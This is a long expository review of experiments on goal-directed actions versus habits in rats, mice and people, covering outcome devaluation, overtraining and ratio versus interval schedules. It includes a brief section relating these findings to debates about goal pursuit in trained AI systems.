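# When natural selection and animal learning yield flexible goal pursuit versus habits

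## What makes an action goal-directed rather than habitual

A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food pellets may keep pressing because it expects a pellet and wants one. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. The rat may instead press because pressing has produced pellets in that chamber before, so that the sight of the lever now triggers the movement whether or not the rat has any use for a pellet. Psychologists call this a habit. An observer cannot tell the two apart by watching the rat, since the lever, the paw and the rate of pressing can all be the same.

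Animals and people show both goal-directed actions and habits. Which one appears depends partly on how the individual learned the response and partly on the learning mechanisms its species evolved. An action's outcome is the specific result it earns, such as a food pellet. An action is goal-directed if it depends on the individual knowing what outcome it brings and currently wanting that outcome. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

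### Belief and desire

*A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) defines goal-directed behaviour in everyday mental terms, as behaviour based on both a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. A rat that knows the lever delivers food but is already full has no reason to press it, and neither does a hungry rat that has never learned that pressing the lever delivers food.

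Using these words doesn't require assuming that the rat has conscious thoughts. They are useful because an experimenter can change the two states separately, by making the pellet repellent or the lever useless, and then see whether the rat presses less. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defended this strict test in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* against critics who thought it too harsh on animals. They argued that people see purpose everywhere, even in a sunflower turning to the light, so the hard part is specifying when a purposive explanation must be given up.

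### The devaluation test

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) reduced rats' desire for a food without changing any belief about how to get it. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. One type was sugar pellets and the other grain pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, repeating this until the rats refused it. The experimental group learned to refuse the food they had earned by pressing, and the control group learned to refuse the free food. Finally, the experimenters returned the lever and counted presses without delivering either food.

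Rats that had learned to dislike the earned food pressed the lever less than rats that had learned to dislike the free food. No rat had received a food it disliked after pressing, because the lever was absent throughout the illness stage. If training had only strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, that link would have remained intact in both groups. The rats must have combined two things they learned separately, that the lever gave a particular food and that this food was now bad.

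In outcome devaluation, experimenters make an outcome unwanted after training, then test whether the action that earned it declines. The size of the decline measures outcome sensitivity, the degree to which behaviour changes when the value of its outcome changes. Devaluation usually reduces a rat's lever pressing without eliminating it. The remaining presses may be habit, so a rat can press both for the food pellet and out of habit in the same session.

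The free food serves as a control for other reasons a rat might press less. A rat might do so because it has recently been ill or has come to dislike the chamber, but both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods. Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another, as a bell may signal food, could also explain a drop in pressing. Smith and Graybiel (2014) note in *Investigating habits* that Pavlovian responses also tend to weaken when the food loses its value, although they are generally insensitive to what the animal's own actions cause. So a drop in responding is not enough to show that the rat believes pressing produces the food. *Actions and Habits* (2018), an account of the theory that two systems control behaviour, therefore separately requires that devaluation act through the relation between action and outcome. Comparison with the control group meets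 that requirement, since the groups differed only in whether the spoiled food was the one they had earned by pressing the lever.

In Adams and Dickinson's first experiment, the rats received the two foods on separate days, so some difference between the days could have affected the result. In a second experiment, they alternated the foods strictly within each session and got the same result. They also checked, in later tests in which the rats could relearn the response, that the control group disliked the free food about as strongly as the experimental group disliked the earned food. A weaker aversion in the control group could have explained the difference in pressing.

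An extinction test delivers no food, so behaviour can reflect only what the rat learned beforehand. If the lever delivered the spoiled pellets, a rat that did not know what the lever produced would press out of habit, get something disgusting, and soon press less. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, reports that rats that have been responding habitually change course quickly once a press brings something aversive. A test with food would therefore mix what the rat already knew with what it learned during the test. Because pressing fades in any case when it earns nothing, researchers look at the difference between the groups.

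Experimenters have since found the effect in monkeys and people using much the same logic, though they no longer rely only on illness to make a food less desirable. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the animals drank their fill of a flavoured liquid food for 45 minutes before each test. On one day they drank the flavour they had earned by pressing the lever, and on another a flavour they had only had elsewhere. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the earned flavour. They had drunk about the same amount of each, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

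A rat that keeps pressing after its food has been devalued is harder to interpret than one that stops. After overtraining, which is training continued long after the animal has learned the response, rats will sometimes keep working for a food they would now refuse, and Smith and Graybiel describe this persistence as a defining mark of habit. But a rat may also persist because it has not learned that the food's value has changed. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that learn to work for sugar solution while hungry and then become thirsty. Thirst changes how hard they work only if they have already had the chance to consume both the solution and dry pellets while thirsty. The other rats work as before, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for habit when they had never learned what the solution was worth to a thirsty rat. With the right controls, a drop in pressing is good evidence of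 goal-directed action, but continued pressing is weaker evidence of habit and needs a check that the devaluation worked.

### Changing what the action causes

Contingency degradation goes to work on the belief instead. The action-outcome contingency is how much more likely the outcome is with the action than without it:

contingency = p(outcome | action) − p(outcome | no action)

Suppose a press brings a pellet 5 times in 100 and nothing comes without a press, so the contingency is 0.05. The experimenter then adds free pellets until a pellet is just as likely without a press as with one. The contingency is now zero and pressing is pointless, although a press still brings a pellet as often as before. A mechanism that strengthened responses whenever reward followed them would not detect the change, but an animal that tracks what its action causes should stop pressing. With still more free food,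 pressing prevents the outcome, and as Balleine explains, responding should then fall even faster.

Goal-directed actions in rats and people adjust selectively to changes in what an action causes. When an animal has two actions with two outcomes, changing what one action causes does not affect the other. This is evidence against the idea that free food merely makes the animal less keen to work. A drawback of this method, which the devaluation test avoids, is that outcomes keep arriving. The result therefore depends on how well the animal learns the new relation as well as on whether its old behaviour relied on the previous one.

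Both tests have helped show that goal-directed and habitual control are distinct processes, not different strengths of one process. Balleine reports that rats with damage to the dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, went on responding as if neither the contingency nor the value of the outcome had changed. Rats with damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum remained sensitive to both changes, even after extensive training. Temporarily shutting down the dorsolateral region immediately made habitual behaviour goal-directed, which suggests that both processes had been running all along and competing for control. If so, a rat that fails a devaluation test may still know what the lever does.

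A practised action becomes fast, smooth and hard to disrupt with distractions, but it can still depend on wanting its result. Smith and Graybiel count these features as helpful markers of habit formation, though they add that such measures do not reveal whether the action is goal-directed or habitual.

### Planning from a model, or acting on stored values

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent can learn from reward, makes a similar distinction. In model-based control, the agent uses a learned model of its environment to predict the consequences of actions and chooses accordingly. In model-free control, it chooses using stored values or tendencies learned from past reward, without predicting consequences.

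A simple case shows why devaluation separates them. A model-based rat values a press by multiplying what it knows about the lever by what it now thinks of the pellet:

value of pressing = p(pellet | press) × current value of a pellet

If one press in ten earns a pellet and a pellet is worth 1, pressing is worth 0.1. Let illness change the worth of a pellet to −1, and pressing is worth −0.1 straight away, before the rat has touched the lever again. A model-free rat keeps only a single number, Q, for pressing in that chamber. After each press it moves Q a little towards the reward r that it has just received:

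Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Training has brought Q to about 0.1. The illness came with no lever present, so it did not change Q, which is still about 0.1 when the test begins. Q falls during the test because every r is zero, but it falls in the same way whichever food made the rat ill.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan explained that using stored values takes little computation. Using a model takes more, but it makes flexible and statistically efficient use of experience. Smith and Graybiel treat model-free control as analogous to habit, though researchers dispute whether the two are the same.

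In this field, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, whether its control is model-based or model-free. The model-based rat and the model-free rat can have the same policy throughout training, pressing whenever the lever is there, and differ only when something changes. Good performance in training is therefore weak evidence of which kind of control produced it.

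### Fixed behaviour, habit and planning

Behaviour can suit an animal's surroundings without being goal-directed or even learned. Three birds might feed on the same red berries for different reasons. The first has an inborn tendency to peck at red things, which experience does not change. The second has a habit of visiting a particular bush because it found food there before. The third has learned which berries the bush holds. All three eat well. But if each bird then falls ill after eating the same kind of berry elsewhere, only the third has reason to avoid the bush. The second will keep returning until its visits turn out badly, and the first will keep pecking at red things.

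Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon whose behaviour looked sensible until the experimenter changed the rules. A small visual stimulus had reliably come before food, and the pigeon pecked at it. Then pecking began to cancel the food, so the stimulus no longer signalled food and the pigeon stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the stimulus again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had objected that animals in such experiments might reasonably go on believing that approach works, since they still get food some of the time. But this pigeon got food on the trials when it held back, and getting that food started it pecking again, which is the reverse of what a belief that pecking is useful would predict.

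The pigeon had learned what the stimulus signalled, but the consequences of pecking did not control its pecking. In nature, approaching a sign of food seldom makes the food vanish, so the tendency serves pigeons well. Heyes and Dickinson credit this good sense to evolution rather than to the individual bird. To find out what the bird itself is doing, one has to test it where its actions have different effects from those they usually have in nature.

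Evolution and learning are nested processes. The outer loop slowly shapes a system, and the inner loop is the fast learning that the system then does itself. For a pigeon, the outer loop is natural selection and the inner loop is learning within its lifetime. For an artificial neural network, the outer loop is the training that adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The inner loop is any learning the trained network does within a single episode while those weights stay fixed.

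Evidence that evolution favours learning in some environment does not show whether it favours habit formation or planning there. If food moves from one generation to the next, an animal that can learn where it is will do better than one with fixed preferences. An animal that only forms habits may gain most of that advantage, because it adjusts whenever its responses stop producing food. Knowing what its actions bring about gives an animal an additional advantage when it can benefit from changing its behaviour before the old response has failed.

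### Two senses of "goal-directed"

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence also use the word "goal-directed", but they usually mean a system that pursues some large aim persistently, over long periods and across many situations, finding new means when old ones fail. Goals in animal experiments are smaller. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* uses "goal" for the internal representation of an outcome that the animal has currently chosen as its target because of its motivational value, and in the typical experiment that outcome is a food pellet. A rat can pass a devaluation test without planning more than a few minutes ahead. It passes when it stops working for a food it no longer wants, whereas writers on AI risk worry about a system that will not give up its aim. From here on, "goal-directed" has the narrow sense used in animal experiments unless otherwise noted.

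This narrow question matters today largely because of the dispute about AI. Developers train AI systems by strengthening whatever performs well, and people disagree about what this produces. Some expect systems that pursue goals by default, while others expect collections of learned responses tied to particular situations. The difference would matter most in situations unlike training. A system that knew what its actions cause could find new ways to reach an outcome its developers never intended. A system of learned responses would be more likely to repeat an old response where it no longer made sense, which can also do harm, though less resourcefully. To pursue large aims past unfamiliar obstacles, a system would probably need something like the rat's knowledge of what its lever does. Such knowledge can exist without any large aim, but the conditions that produce it in animals are still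 relevant to the dispute.

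## Experiments on long training in rats and people

Most people assume that repeating an action often enough turns it into a habit, and psychologists have long said the same of rats. The experimental evidence for this began with Adams, who had worked with Dickinson on the first devaluation tests. Adams then tested whether devaluation would still reduce lever pressing after much longer training, and published the results in *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982).

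As Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, rats with moderate training pressed less once Adams had devalued their food, as rats had in the earlier work. The moderately trained rats had earned their food on a ratio schedule, in which each press has a fixed chance of earning food or a set number of presses earns it. After extended training, rats kept pressing just as often for food they no longer wanted.

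In Adams's other experiments, the spacing of the training sessions also affected whether devaluation reduced pressing, so the amount of training could not predict this on its own. Rats that press for longer also eat more pellets, so the last experiment tried to separate the effects of practice and food. The results suggested that exposure to the food, rather than practice at pressing, had made the rats insensitive to devaluation.

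Later papers mostly cite Adams for the first result, although the last result undermines the usual explanation that repeating an action makes it habitual. If the habit depends on eating many pellets, then long training can produce it without repetition being the cause.

Researchers still find it hard to separate the effects of reward rate from those of the amount of food eaten. In the first experiment of *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025), rats worked on interval schedules, in which the first press after a wait earns food. Pressing stayed sensitive to devaluation when the wait averaged 90 seconds but not when it averaged 15. The rats spent equal time on the two schedules, so they also ate far more food on the 15-second schedule.

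### Two systems in one rat

If long training does make a rat insensitive to devaluation, the rat may have lost its knowledge of what the lever produces, or it may still have that knowledge but not use it. *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (Killcross and Coutureau, 2003) investigated this by comparing intact rats with rats that had damage to one of two neighbouring regions near the front of the brain, the prelimbic and infralimbic cortex.

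As Adams had found, devaluing the food made the intact rats work less for it after limited training but not after extended training. Devaluation had no effect on rats with prelimbic damage after either amount of training, as if they had formed only habits from the start. Rats with infralimbic damage worked less for the devalued food even after extended training, as they did after limited training.

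Extended training does not by itself stop a rat from knowing what the lever produces. Something else must happen before the habit takes over, and in rats this seems to require the infralimbic region. Killcross and Coutureau concluded that this region allows the effects of long training to override goal-directed behaviour.

Damage to the striatum has similar effects. Balleine reported that rats with dorsolateral damage stay goal-directed even after extensive training. *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* credits this finding to Yin and colleagues (2004) and cites their 2005 work as showing that dorsomedial damage makes habitual behaviour appear early in training. These results would be hard to explain if the amount of training alone determined whether a rat's pressing was goal-directed or habitual.

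### Rats that stay goal-directed

Other laboratories trained rats for a long time and found no loss of sensitivity. Colwill and Rescorla did so in the 1980s with rats that had learned more than one action, each with its own outcome. Watson and colleagues report that animals trained this way generally stay goal-directed, possibly because having a choice keeps their attention on what each action produces.

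Garr and colleagues (2021) used ratio schedules, as Adams had, and found that goal-directed control persisted or even strengthened with overtraining. This result challenges Adams's findings more directly than the work with several actions does. Watson and colleagues now describe the overtraining effect on ratio schedules as difficult to replicate.

An earlier experiment shows that rats can become well practised at a task and still be goal-directed. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence*, gave rats two levers and rewarded only a left press followed by a right press. They trained 28 rats for 20 daily sessions and 27 rats for 60. Each session ended after 50 pellets or half an hour, so the 60-session group could earn up to 3,000 pellets. By the end, these rats chose the correct sequence more often, completed it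 more times per minute and varied less in how long they took to start.

Before each test, the rats could eat as much as they wanted of either the pellet they had worked for or a different one. They then had five minutes with the levers and no food. Both groups performed fewer left-right sequences after filling up on the pellet that sequence had earned, and no other sequence declined. Forty extra days of practice had made the behaviour more automatic, but not a habit as measured by the devaluation test.

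The extra practice did change where in the sequence the rats hesitated. After 20 days, devaluation made them slower to start but not slower to finish. After 60 days, it made them slower to finish, with no reliable effect on how quickly they started. The 60-day result was roughly the opposite of what would be expected under the theory Garr and Delamater had set out to test, in which an animal considers the outcome when deciding whether to start a well-learned sequence, then runs through the rest automatically.

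The method of devaluation may explain part of the disagreement with Adams. Watson and colleagues note that experimenters detect habits more reliably when they make a food unpleasant through illness than when they let the animal eat its fill. Being full is a change from the conditions of training, and it might prompt a rat to pay attention to what it is doing. But the method can't be the whole explanation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes experiments in which Thrailkill and colleagues trained rats for 4, 22 or 66 sessions to press while a tone was on, and then devalued the food through illness. Devaluation reduced pressing in every group.

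Some experiments have found the reverse of the expected order. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning characteristically initiated with outcome devaluation-insensitivity and generalized action selection*, rats had 2, 8 or 16 sessions on an interval schedule, and only those with 16 pressed less after devaluation. A rat is very unlikely to form a strong habit in two sessions, so perhaps the rats learned that pressing was worthwhile before they learned exactly what it earned.

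Overtrained animals sometimes keep pressing for a devalued reward even when they have more than one lever. *The differential effects of the amount of training on sensitivity of distinct actions* (2021) describes mice that practised extensively with two levers and two rewards. They kept pressing for a reward that had become noxious, though they immediately adjusted their licking and their checking for the reward. This adjustment rules out the simplest alternative explanation of their pressing, that they had not noticed the reward was now bad.

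### Sudden switches in mice

Nearly all of this research tests one group early in training and another late. This design can't show when each animal changed, and group averages would look gradual even if each animal changed suddenly.

Moore, Wang and colleagues, in *Revealing abrupt transitions from goal-directed to habitual behavior*, found a way to follow individual mice from trial to trial. Experimenters usually restrict an animal's water to make it work for a drink, so it wants the drink nearly all the time. These mice always had water in their home cages, but it was unpleasantly acidic. They could get plain water by responding to one sound and not another. Since they were never very thirsty, they responded for a while and then lost interest for a while, as one would expect of an animal that works only when it wants the result.

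After thousands of trials the fluctuations stopped, and from then on the mice always responded to the sound that signalled water. Devaluing the water no longer affected their responding, which suggests that they had not simply come to want plain water more consistently. Their movements had also become more automatic, and their pupils reacted less to errors. Mice with damage to the dorsolateral striatum on both sides never made the switch.

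The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026. The title of Johns Hopkins University's announcement, *Habits form far faster than science previously thought, new research shows*, is easy to misread. The change to habit was fast, from one trial to the next according to Moore, the lead author, but it came only after very long training. The announcement also reports that some mice went back to goal-directed behaviour after a long period of habit, which should not be possible if the habit had replaced their knowledge of the outcome.

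If rats also switch suddenly, and at different times, two laboratories could give their rats the same number of sessions and get different results because more animals had switched in one group than in the other. This could explain some of the conflicting results, but nobody has shown that it happened in the older experiments, and it would not easily explain rats whose goal-directed control grows stronger with training.

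### Training people for longer

For years, the evidence that long training makes people's actions insensitive to their outcomes came from a single experiment. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had 31 people earn two kinds of snack by pressing keys when abstract patterns appeared on a screen. Sixteen trained for one day and fifteen for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal, and pressed the keys again in a test without rewards. People with one day of training pressed less for the snack they were tired of, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

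Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried and failed five times to produce such an effect, as they reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). In the first experiment, 74 students learned to avoid mild electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal on the same side. One group practised twice with each warning signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants that it would receive no more shocks, and counted how often they still pressed the pedal for that side. Responses to the harmless signal fell by an average of 74%, compared with 2% for the signal that still seemed to threaten a shock. The extra practice made no significant difference to how much responses fell.

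Thirty-three trials is little practice by the standards of animal research, and the task was very easy because participants could ignore one side of the screen. The second experiment therefore gave some participants more practice and showed abstract images in the centre of the screen instead of signals on either side. It also replaced the shocks with unpleasant noises. Three groups of 24 people practised 4, 48 or 96 times with each image. Responses to the image that no longer signalled a noise fell by 79% on average. The differences between the groups were close to significant, but not in the direction that habit theory predicts, because the people with the most practice adjusted about as well as those with the least.

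In the third experiment, de Wit and colleagues compared strong and weak training in the same 43 people, so that differences between individuals could not hide an effect. Participants pressed a left or right key in response to logos and earned fictitious coins. They saw some logos 160 times over three days and others 32 times on the last day only. A pretend stock market crash then made some coins costly to collect, and the logos appeared in quick succession for one second each. Participants did not make more mistaken responses to the logos they had seen 160 times than to the others. The last two experiments, run independently of each other, used the snack task of Tricomi and colleagues and did not reproduce their result.

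Pool and colleagues (2022) then ran the snack task in several laboratories with an analysis plan fixed in advance. Devaluation reduced responding about equally after short and long training. In an unplanned analysis of individuals, they found that about a third of the participants had adjusted their pressing, while two thirds pressed about equally for both snacks. The minority had changed so much that the whole group appeared goal-directed on average. Pool and colleagues suggested that one day of the task is enough to create habits in most people, so extra training would add little. People who reported more worry and discontent were more likely to keep pressing for the devalued snack.

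Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated the task inside a brain scanner. Tricomi's participants had also been scanned, and the stress of scanning might encourage habits. The results were almost identical to those of Pool and colleagues, including the persistent majority.

A more mundane explanation for that majority is that they still wanted the snack, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation*. A participant who is full of chocolate does not have to eat the chocolate earned during the test, and may be happy to take some home. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, or kept pressing because there was nothing else to do.

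Vázquez-Millán and colleagues kept the task but replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth real money. They trained 55 students with two blocks of trials on one day and 52 with twelve blocks over three days. Then they announced that one of the two treasures would now reduce the student's earnings. The length of training again made no significant difference to how much people adjusted. This time most people adjusted (71 of 107), and the proportion was higher after long training (40 of 52) than after short (31 of 55). If one day of training had already made habits as strong as they could get, neither of the last two results should have occurred.

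They also found that people who rated the devalued treasure as less unpleasant tended to change their behaviour less. They found the same relation when they reanalysed the data from Pool and Gera, this time measuring how much each person's liking for the snack had dropped. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so they don't show that a failure to devalue the reward explains everyone who persisted. But pleasantness ratings are only a rough measure of what someone wants, so they would tend to understate the connection.

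The comparison with the snack experiments is imperfect because Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not test a group with food, and an explicit warning about losing money may prompt people to think about their actions in a way that a full stomach does not. They reply that the experiments that have found effects of long training in people also relied on instructions. Their result is still a strong reason to doubt that the snack task produces habits in a day.

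Changing what an action causes has not revealed the effect either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments. In the first, 50 students could respond once a second to a shape on the screen. During training, a response brought coins with probability 0.6 and waiting brought none. Each student had 24 two-minute training blocks with one shape and 6 with another. In the test, a response still brought coins with probability 0.6, but waiting now brought them with probability 0.9, so the contingency fell from 0.6 to −0.3 and responding earned fewer coins than waiting.

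Students had been responding in about 90% of the available seconds. After the contingency changed, they cut this to 38% for the shape they had practised with more and 36% for the other. The data favoured no overtraining effect by about seven to one, and the other two experiments found none either. Individuals varied widely in how well they noticed the change, which makes the test less sensitive, but they clearly did not stay flexible for lack of practice with the more familiar shape.

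### Inferring habit from the absence of an effect

The dispute over the snack task comes from a general weakness in the evidence. Researchers classify a person or rat as habitual when devaluation fails to change its behaviour, but an experiment can fail to find a change for many other reasons. Watson and colleagues list the main ones. The animal may be confused, may not have learned which action earns which outcome, or may be trying things out because food has stopped coming. Many animal experiments also use too few animals to detect a moderate difference reliably.

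The length of the test can affect whether behaviour is classed as goal-directed or habitual. The difference in pressing for valued and devalued outcomes is usually largest in the first minutes and shrinks as all pressing fades. An experimenter who analyses a longer period is therefore more likely to find habit in the same animals.

The psychologist Jan De Houwer has taken the objection furthest. In one experiment, people who regularly ate popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, which psychologists interpreted as habit. De Houwer replied that they may have eaten it because they think a film isn't complete without popcorn, even if it's stale. By this reasoning, any action that looks like a habit could be aimed at a goal the experimenter had not thought of.

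The proposal is hard to test because one could say this about any behaviour. Watson and colleagues answer it with the example of someone who sets out to visit a friend at the weekend and drives to work by mistake. It is hard to name a goal that the drive to work serves. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) draw on several fields of research to argue that settings, times of day and preceding actions can trigger habits without first activating a goal. They would rather see experiments on when habits and goals each guide behaviour than another attempt to prove that only one process exists.

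The lesion experiments answer the statistical part of the objection, that overtrained rats seemed habitual only because the test was too noisy to detect their sensitivity. Killcross and Coutureau found that damaging the infralimbic cortex made this sensitivity easy to detect, which should not happen if noise were the explanation. Their case for habit therefore rests on a difference between groups of rats as well as on the absence of a difference within one group.

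In 1994, Colwill looked for direct evidence that rats link situations with responses. Rats first learned to poke their noses into a hole when a light was on and to pull a handle when a tone sounded, both for the same food. They then learned to press a lever for sucrose and to pull a chain for a different carbohydrate. Finally, with no light or tone, poking the hole earned sucrose and pulling the handle earned the other carbohydrate. When the lever and chain were available, the light selectively affected lever pressing and the tone selectively affected chain pulling.

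The rats had never pressed the lever with the light on. The light and the tone had originally signalled the same food, so the rats could not have been using that food as a guide. The light must have reminded them of the nose poke, which now shared an outcome with the lever. This is good evidence that a rat can link a light with a response. Colwill's experiment did not test whether the link can drive the response when the rat does not want the outcome.

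### Habits under time pressure

A more practical way around the problem is to look for something that increases with practice. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) did this by controlling how much time people had to think. Participants learned to press a different key for each of four symbols. Some did at least 20 trials and stopped soon after they could do it correctly, while others practised for 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols.

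When participants had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, those with four days of practice often pressed the old key. Those with little practice did not make this mistake. With a fraction of a second more, even the heavily practised group pressed the new key. Long practice had strengthened a response that the symbol triggered very quickly, but people could override it.

Hardwick and colleagues changed which key was correct but not the value of being correct, so their experiment does not measure exactly the same thing as devaluation. Luque and colleagues (2020) came closer by letting people earn diamonds whose value could change, so that the best response to a familiar signal sometimes changed too. After three days of training, but not after one, people were slower on the trials that called for a different response. They usually got these trials right, so counting only errors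 would have missed the effect. This effect, too, appeared only under time pressure.

Both results help to explain why de Wit and her colleagues found no effect of practice, since participants in the snack task work at their own pace and have time to think. But some of de Wit's other tests had time limits, including one second per logo, and still showed no effect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point out that the successful experiments also required people to replace an old response with a new one, whereas devaluation tests only require them to withhold a response. Du and Haith (2025) found that with practice, the choice of which response to give becomes habitual more readily than the decision whether to respond. People might therefore find it easy to avoid pressing a key but hard to press a different one. The amount of practice also varied, from 33 trials per signal in de Wit's first experiment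 to 4,000 trials in Hardwick's.

In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), participants suppressed a practised response when it conflicted with their explicit goal and used it when it fit that goal. An observer who saw only the second case could not tell from the fast, automatic behaviour whether the person also wanted its result.

### What overtraining does

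There is fairly good evidence in both rats and people that long practice makes a response quicker, more uniform and more easily triggered by a familiar situation. Practice does not reliably make the response insensitive to the value of its outcome. Even when it does, the animal or person may still know what the action produces. People can regain control of the response within a fraction of a second, and some mice have regained it after a long period of habit.

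Watson and colleagues suggest a reason why more training need not favour habit. Each rewarded press is a chance to connect the lever with pressing, but also to connect pressing with food. They know of very little evidence that the first connection should grow faster than the second.

Dickinson proposed in 1985 that repetition matters mainly because it makes behaviour uniform. A rat new to the lever presses quickly at some times and slowly at others, and can notice that food comes more often when it presses quickly. Once the rat settles into a steady pace, it no longer gets that evidence. If this is right, long training is one of several ways to weaken the connection an animal experiences between its behaviour and its rewards, and an experimenter should be able to weaken or preserve that connection without changing the amount of training.

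## Experiments comparing ratio and interval schedules

Experimenters can weaken the connection between how fast a rat presses a lever and how much food it gets by changing the rule that delivers the food. A ratio schedule resembles a food source that does not run out. Every press has the same chance of earning a pellet, however recently the last one came, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets about twice as much food. An interval schedule resembles a source that empties and refills, as a flower does with nectar. After the rat takes a pellet, pressing earns nothing until another becomes available, which a single press then collects.

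Researchers discovered how much the schedule matters after several of them failed, between 1974 and 1980, to reduce rats' lever pressing by devaluing the food it had earned. Perez and Dickinson point out that these experiments all used interval schedules. Adams and Dickinson, whose experiment worked, had used a ratio schedule.

### Matching the rewards

Ratio and interval schedules are difficult to compare fairly because animals earn different amounts of food on them. In *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, mice on a commonly used ratio schedule earned 0.12 rewards a minute, while mice on a commonly used interval schedule earned 0.67. If only one group became habitual, the difference in reward could be the reason.

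Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) dealt with this by yoking, in which one animal's results determine another's schedule. In their first comparison, they gave each ratio rat the same probability of reward per press that an interval rat had experienced. If one press in 12 had earned food for the interval rat, for example, each press by its ratio partner had a 1 in 12 chance of earning food. Devaluing the food reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group.

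Rats press faster on ratio schedules, so the ratio group still got more food per minute in the first comparison. To correct for this, the second comparison made food available to each interval rat as often as its partner in the ratio group had earned it. Devaluing the food again reduced pressing only in the ratio group.

The interval rats in the second comparison pressed more slowly than the ratio rats for the same amount of food, so each of their presses was more likely to produce a pellet. This is hard to explain with the model-based account described earlier, in which a rat values a press by multiplying the probability of a pellet by the pellet's value. By that calculation, the interval rats had at least as much reason as the ratio rats to press during training, and just as much reason to stop once the pellets were spoiled.

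Other laboratories have replicated the difference many times. For example, in *Orbital Frontal Cortex Projections to Secondary Motor Cortex Mediate Exploitation*, Schreiner and Gremel (2018) let mice eat their fill of the food they had worked for. Mice trained on a ratio schedule then pressed the lever less, but mice trained on an interval schedule did not.

### What faster pressing earns

A feedback function describes how the rate of reward depends on the rate of responding. For a ratio schedule it is a straight line:

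Y = nB

Here Y is the number of outcomes per minute, B is the number of responses per minute, and n is the probability that a response earns an outcome. For an interval schedule, researchers still debate the exact form, but a widely accepted version is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average time in minutes before the next outcome becomes available, and a is a constant that depends on the experiment and on how the animal spaces its responses.

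If n is 1/20, t is one minute and a is 1, a rat that goes from 30 to 60 presses a minute on the ratio schedule doubles its food, from 1.5 pellets a minute to 3. On the interval schedule, the same increase raises its food from 30/31 of a pellet a minute to 60/61, a gain of less than 2%. The interval curve is nearly flat at high rates but steeper at low ones, where a rat that goes from one press a minute to two gets a third more food.

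Interval schedules also reward pausing. If a pellet has a 1 in 60 chance of becoming available each second, a press one second after the last one has a 1 in 60 chance of earning one. After a 10-second pause the chance is about 15%, and after a minute it is about 63%. On a ratio schedule, waiting doesn't change the chance that the next press earns a pellet.

To separate these two features, researchers use a regulated-probability interval schedule, which sets the chance of reward before each response according to the animal's recent pace. If the target is one reward every 10 seconds, each response has a 0.1 probability of reward when the animal responds once a second and 0.05 when it responds twice a second. Responding faster still earns almost no extra reward, but waiting before a particular response no longer makes that response more likely to be rewarded.

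Perez, Zhukovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Human instrumental performance in ratio and interval contingencies*, had 45 students put virtual coins into sweet dispensers that worked on either an interval schedule or a ratio schedule with the same probability of reward. The students used both dispensers equally when only one was on at a time, but put more coins into the ratio dispenser when they could choose. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate* found that people respond faster on ratio schedules, whether the two schedules are matched for probability or rate of reward. In rats, one experiment found faster pressing on the ratio schedule and two found no difference.

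These experiments suggest that people notice whether responding faster earns more reward, but they measured how fast people responded and did not test whether people would stop if the reward lost its value. Rats choosing between two levers stay goal-directed even when both levers are on interval schedules, which is better evidence that pausing is not what makes rats habitual.

A rat that pressed exactly once every two seconds could not tell a random interval schedule from a random ratio schedule, because every press on the interval schedule would be equally likely to earn a reward.

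### Rate correlation theory

Dickinson (1985) assumed that animals learn what an action produces from the correlation between how fast they act and how often the outcome arrives. He built on Baum (1973), who plotted the number of responses in successive stretches of a session against the number of rewards. Perez and Dickinson turned Dickinson's proposal into a model that makes numerical predictions.

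The simulated rat remembers the last 400 seconds as 20 samples of 20 seconds each. For each sample it stores the number of presses, b, and the number of pellets, r. Whenever a new sample ends, it discards the oldest one and computes

rate correlation = cov(b, r) / (s_b × s_r)

The covariance, cov(b, r), is positive when samples with more presses than average also tend to have more pellets than average. Dividing it by the standard deviations of presses and pellets, s_b and s_r, puts it on a scale from −1 to 1.

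Suppose a rat presses 5, 10, 15 and 20 times in four samples. A ratio schedule that rewards one press in five might deliver 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, so the correlation between presses and pellets would be 1. An interval schedule might deliver the same ten pellets as 3, 2, 2 and 3, for a correlation of 0.

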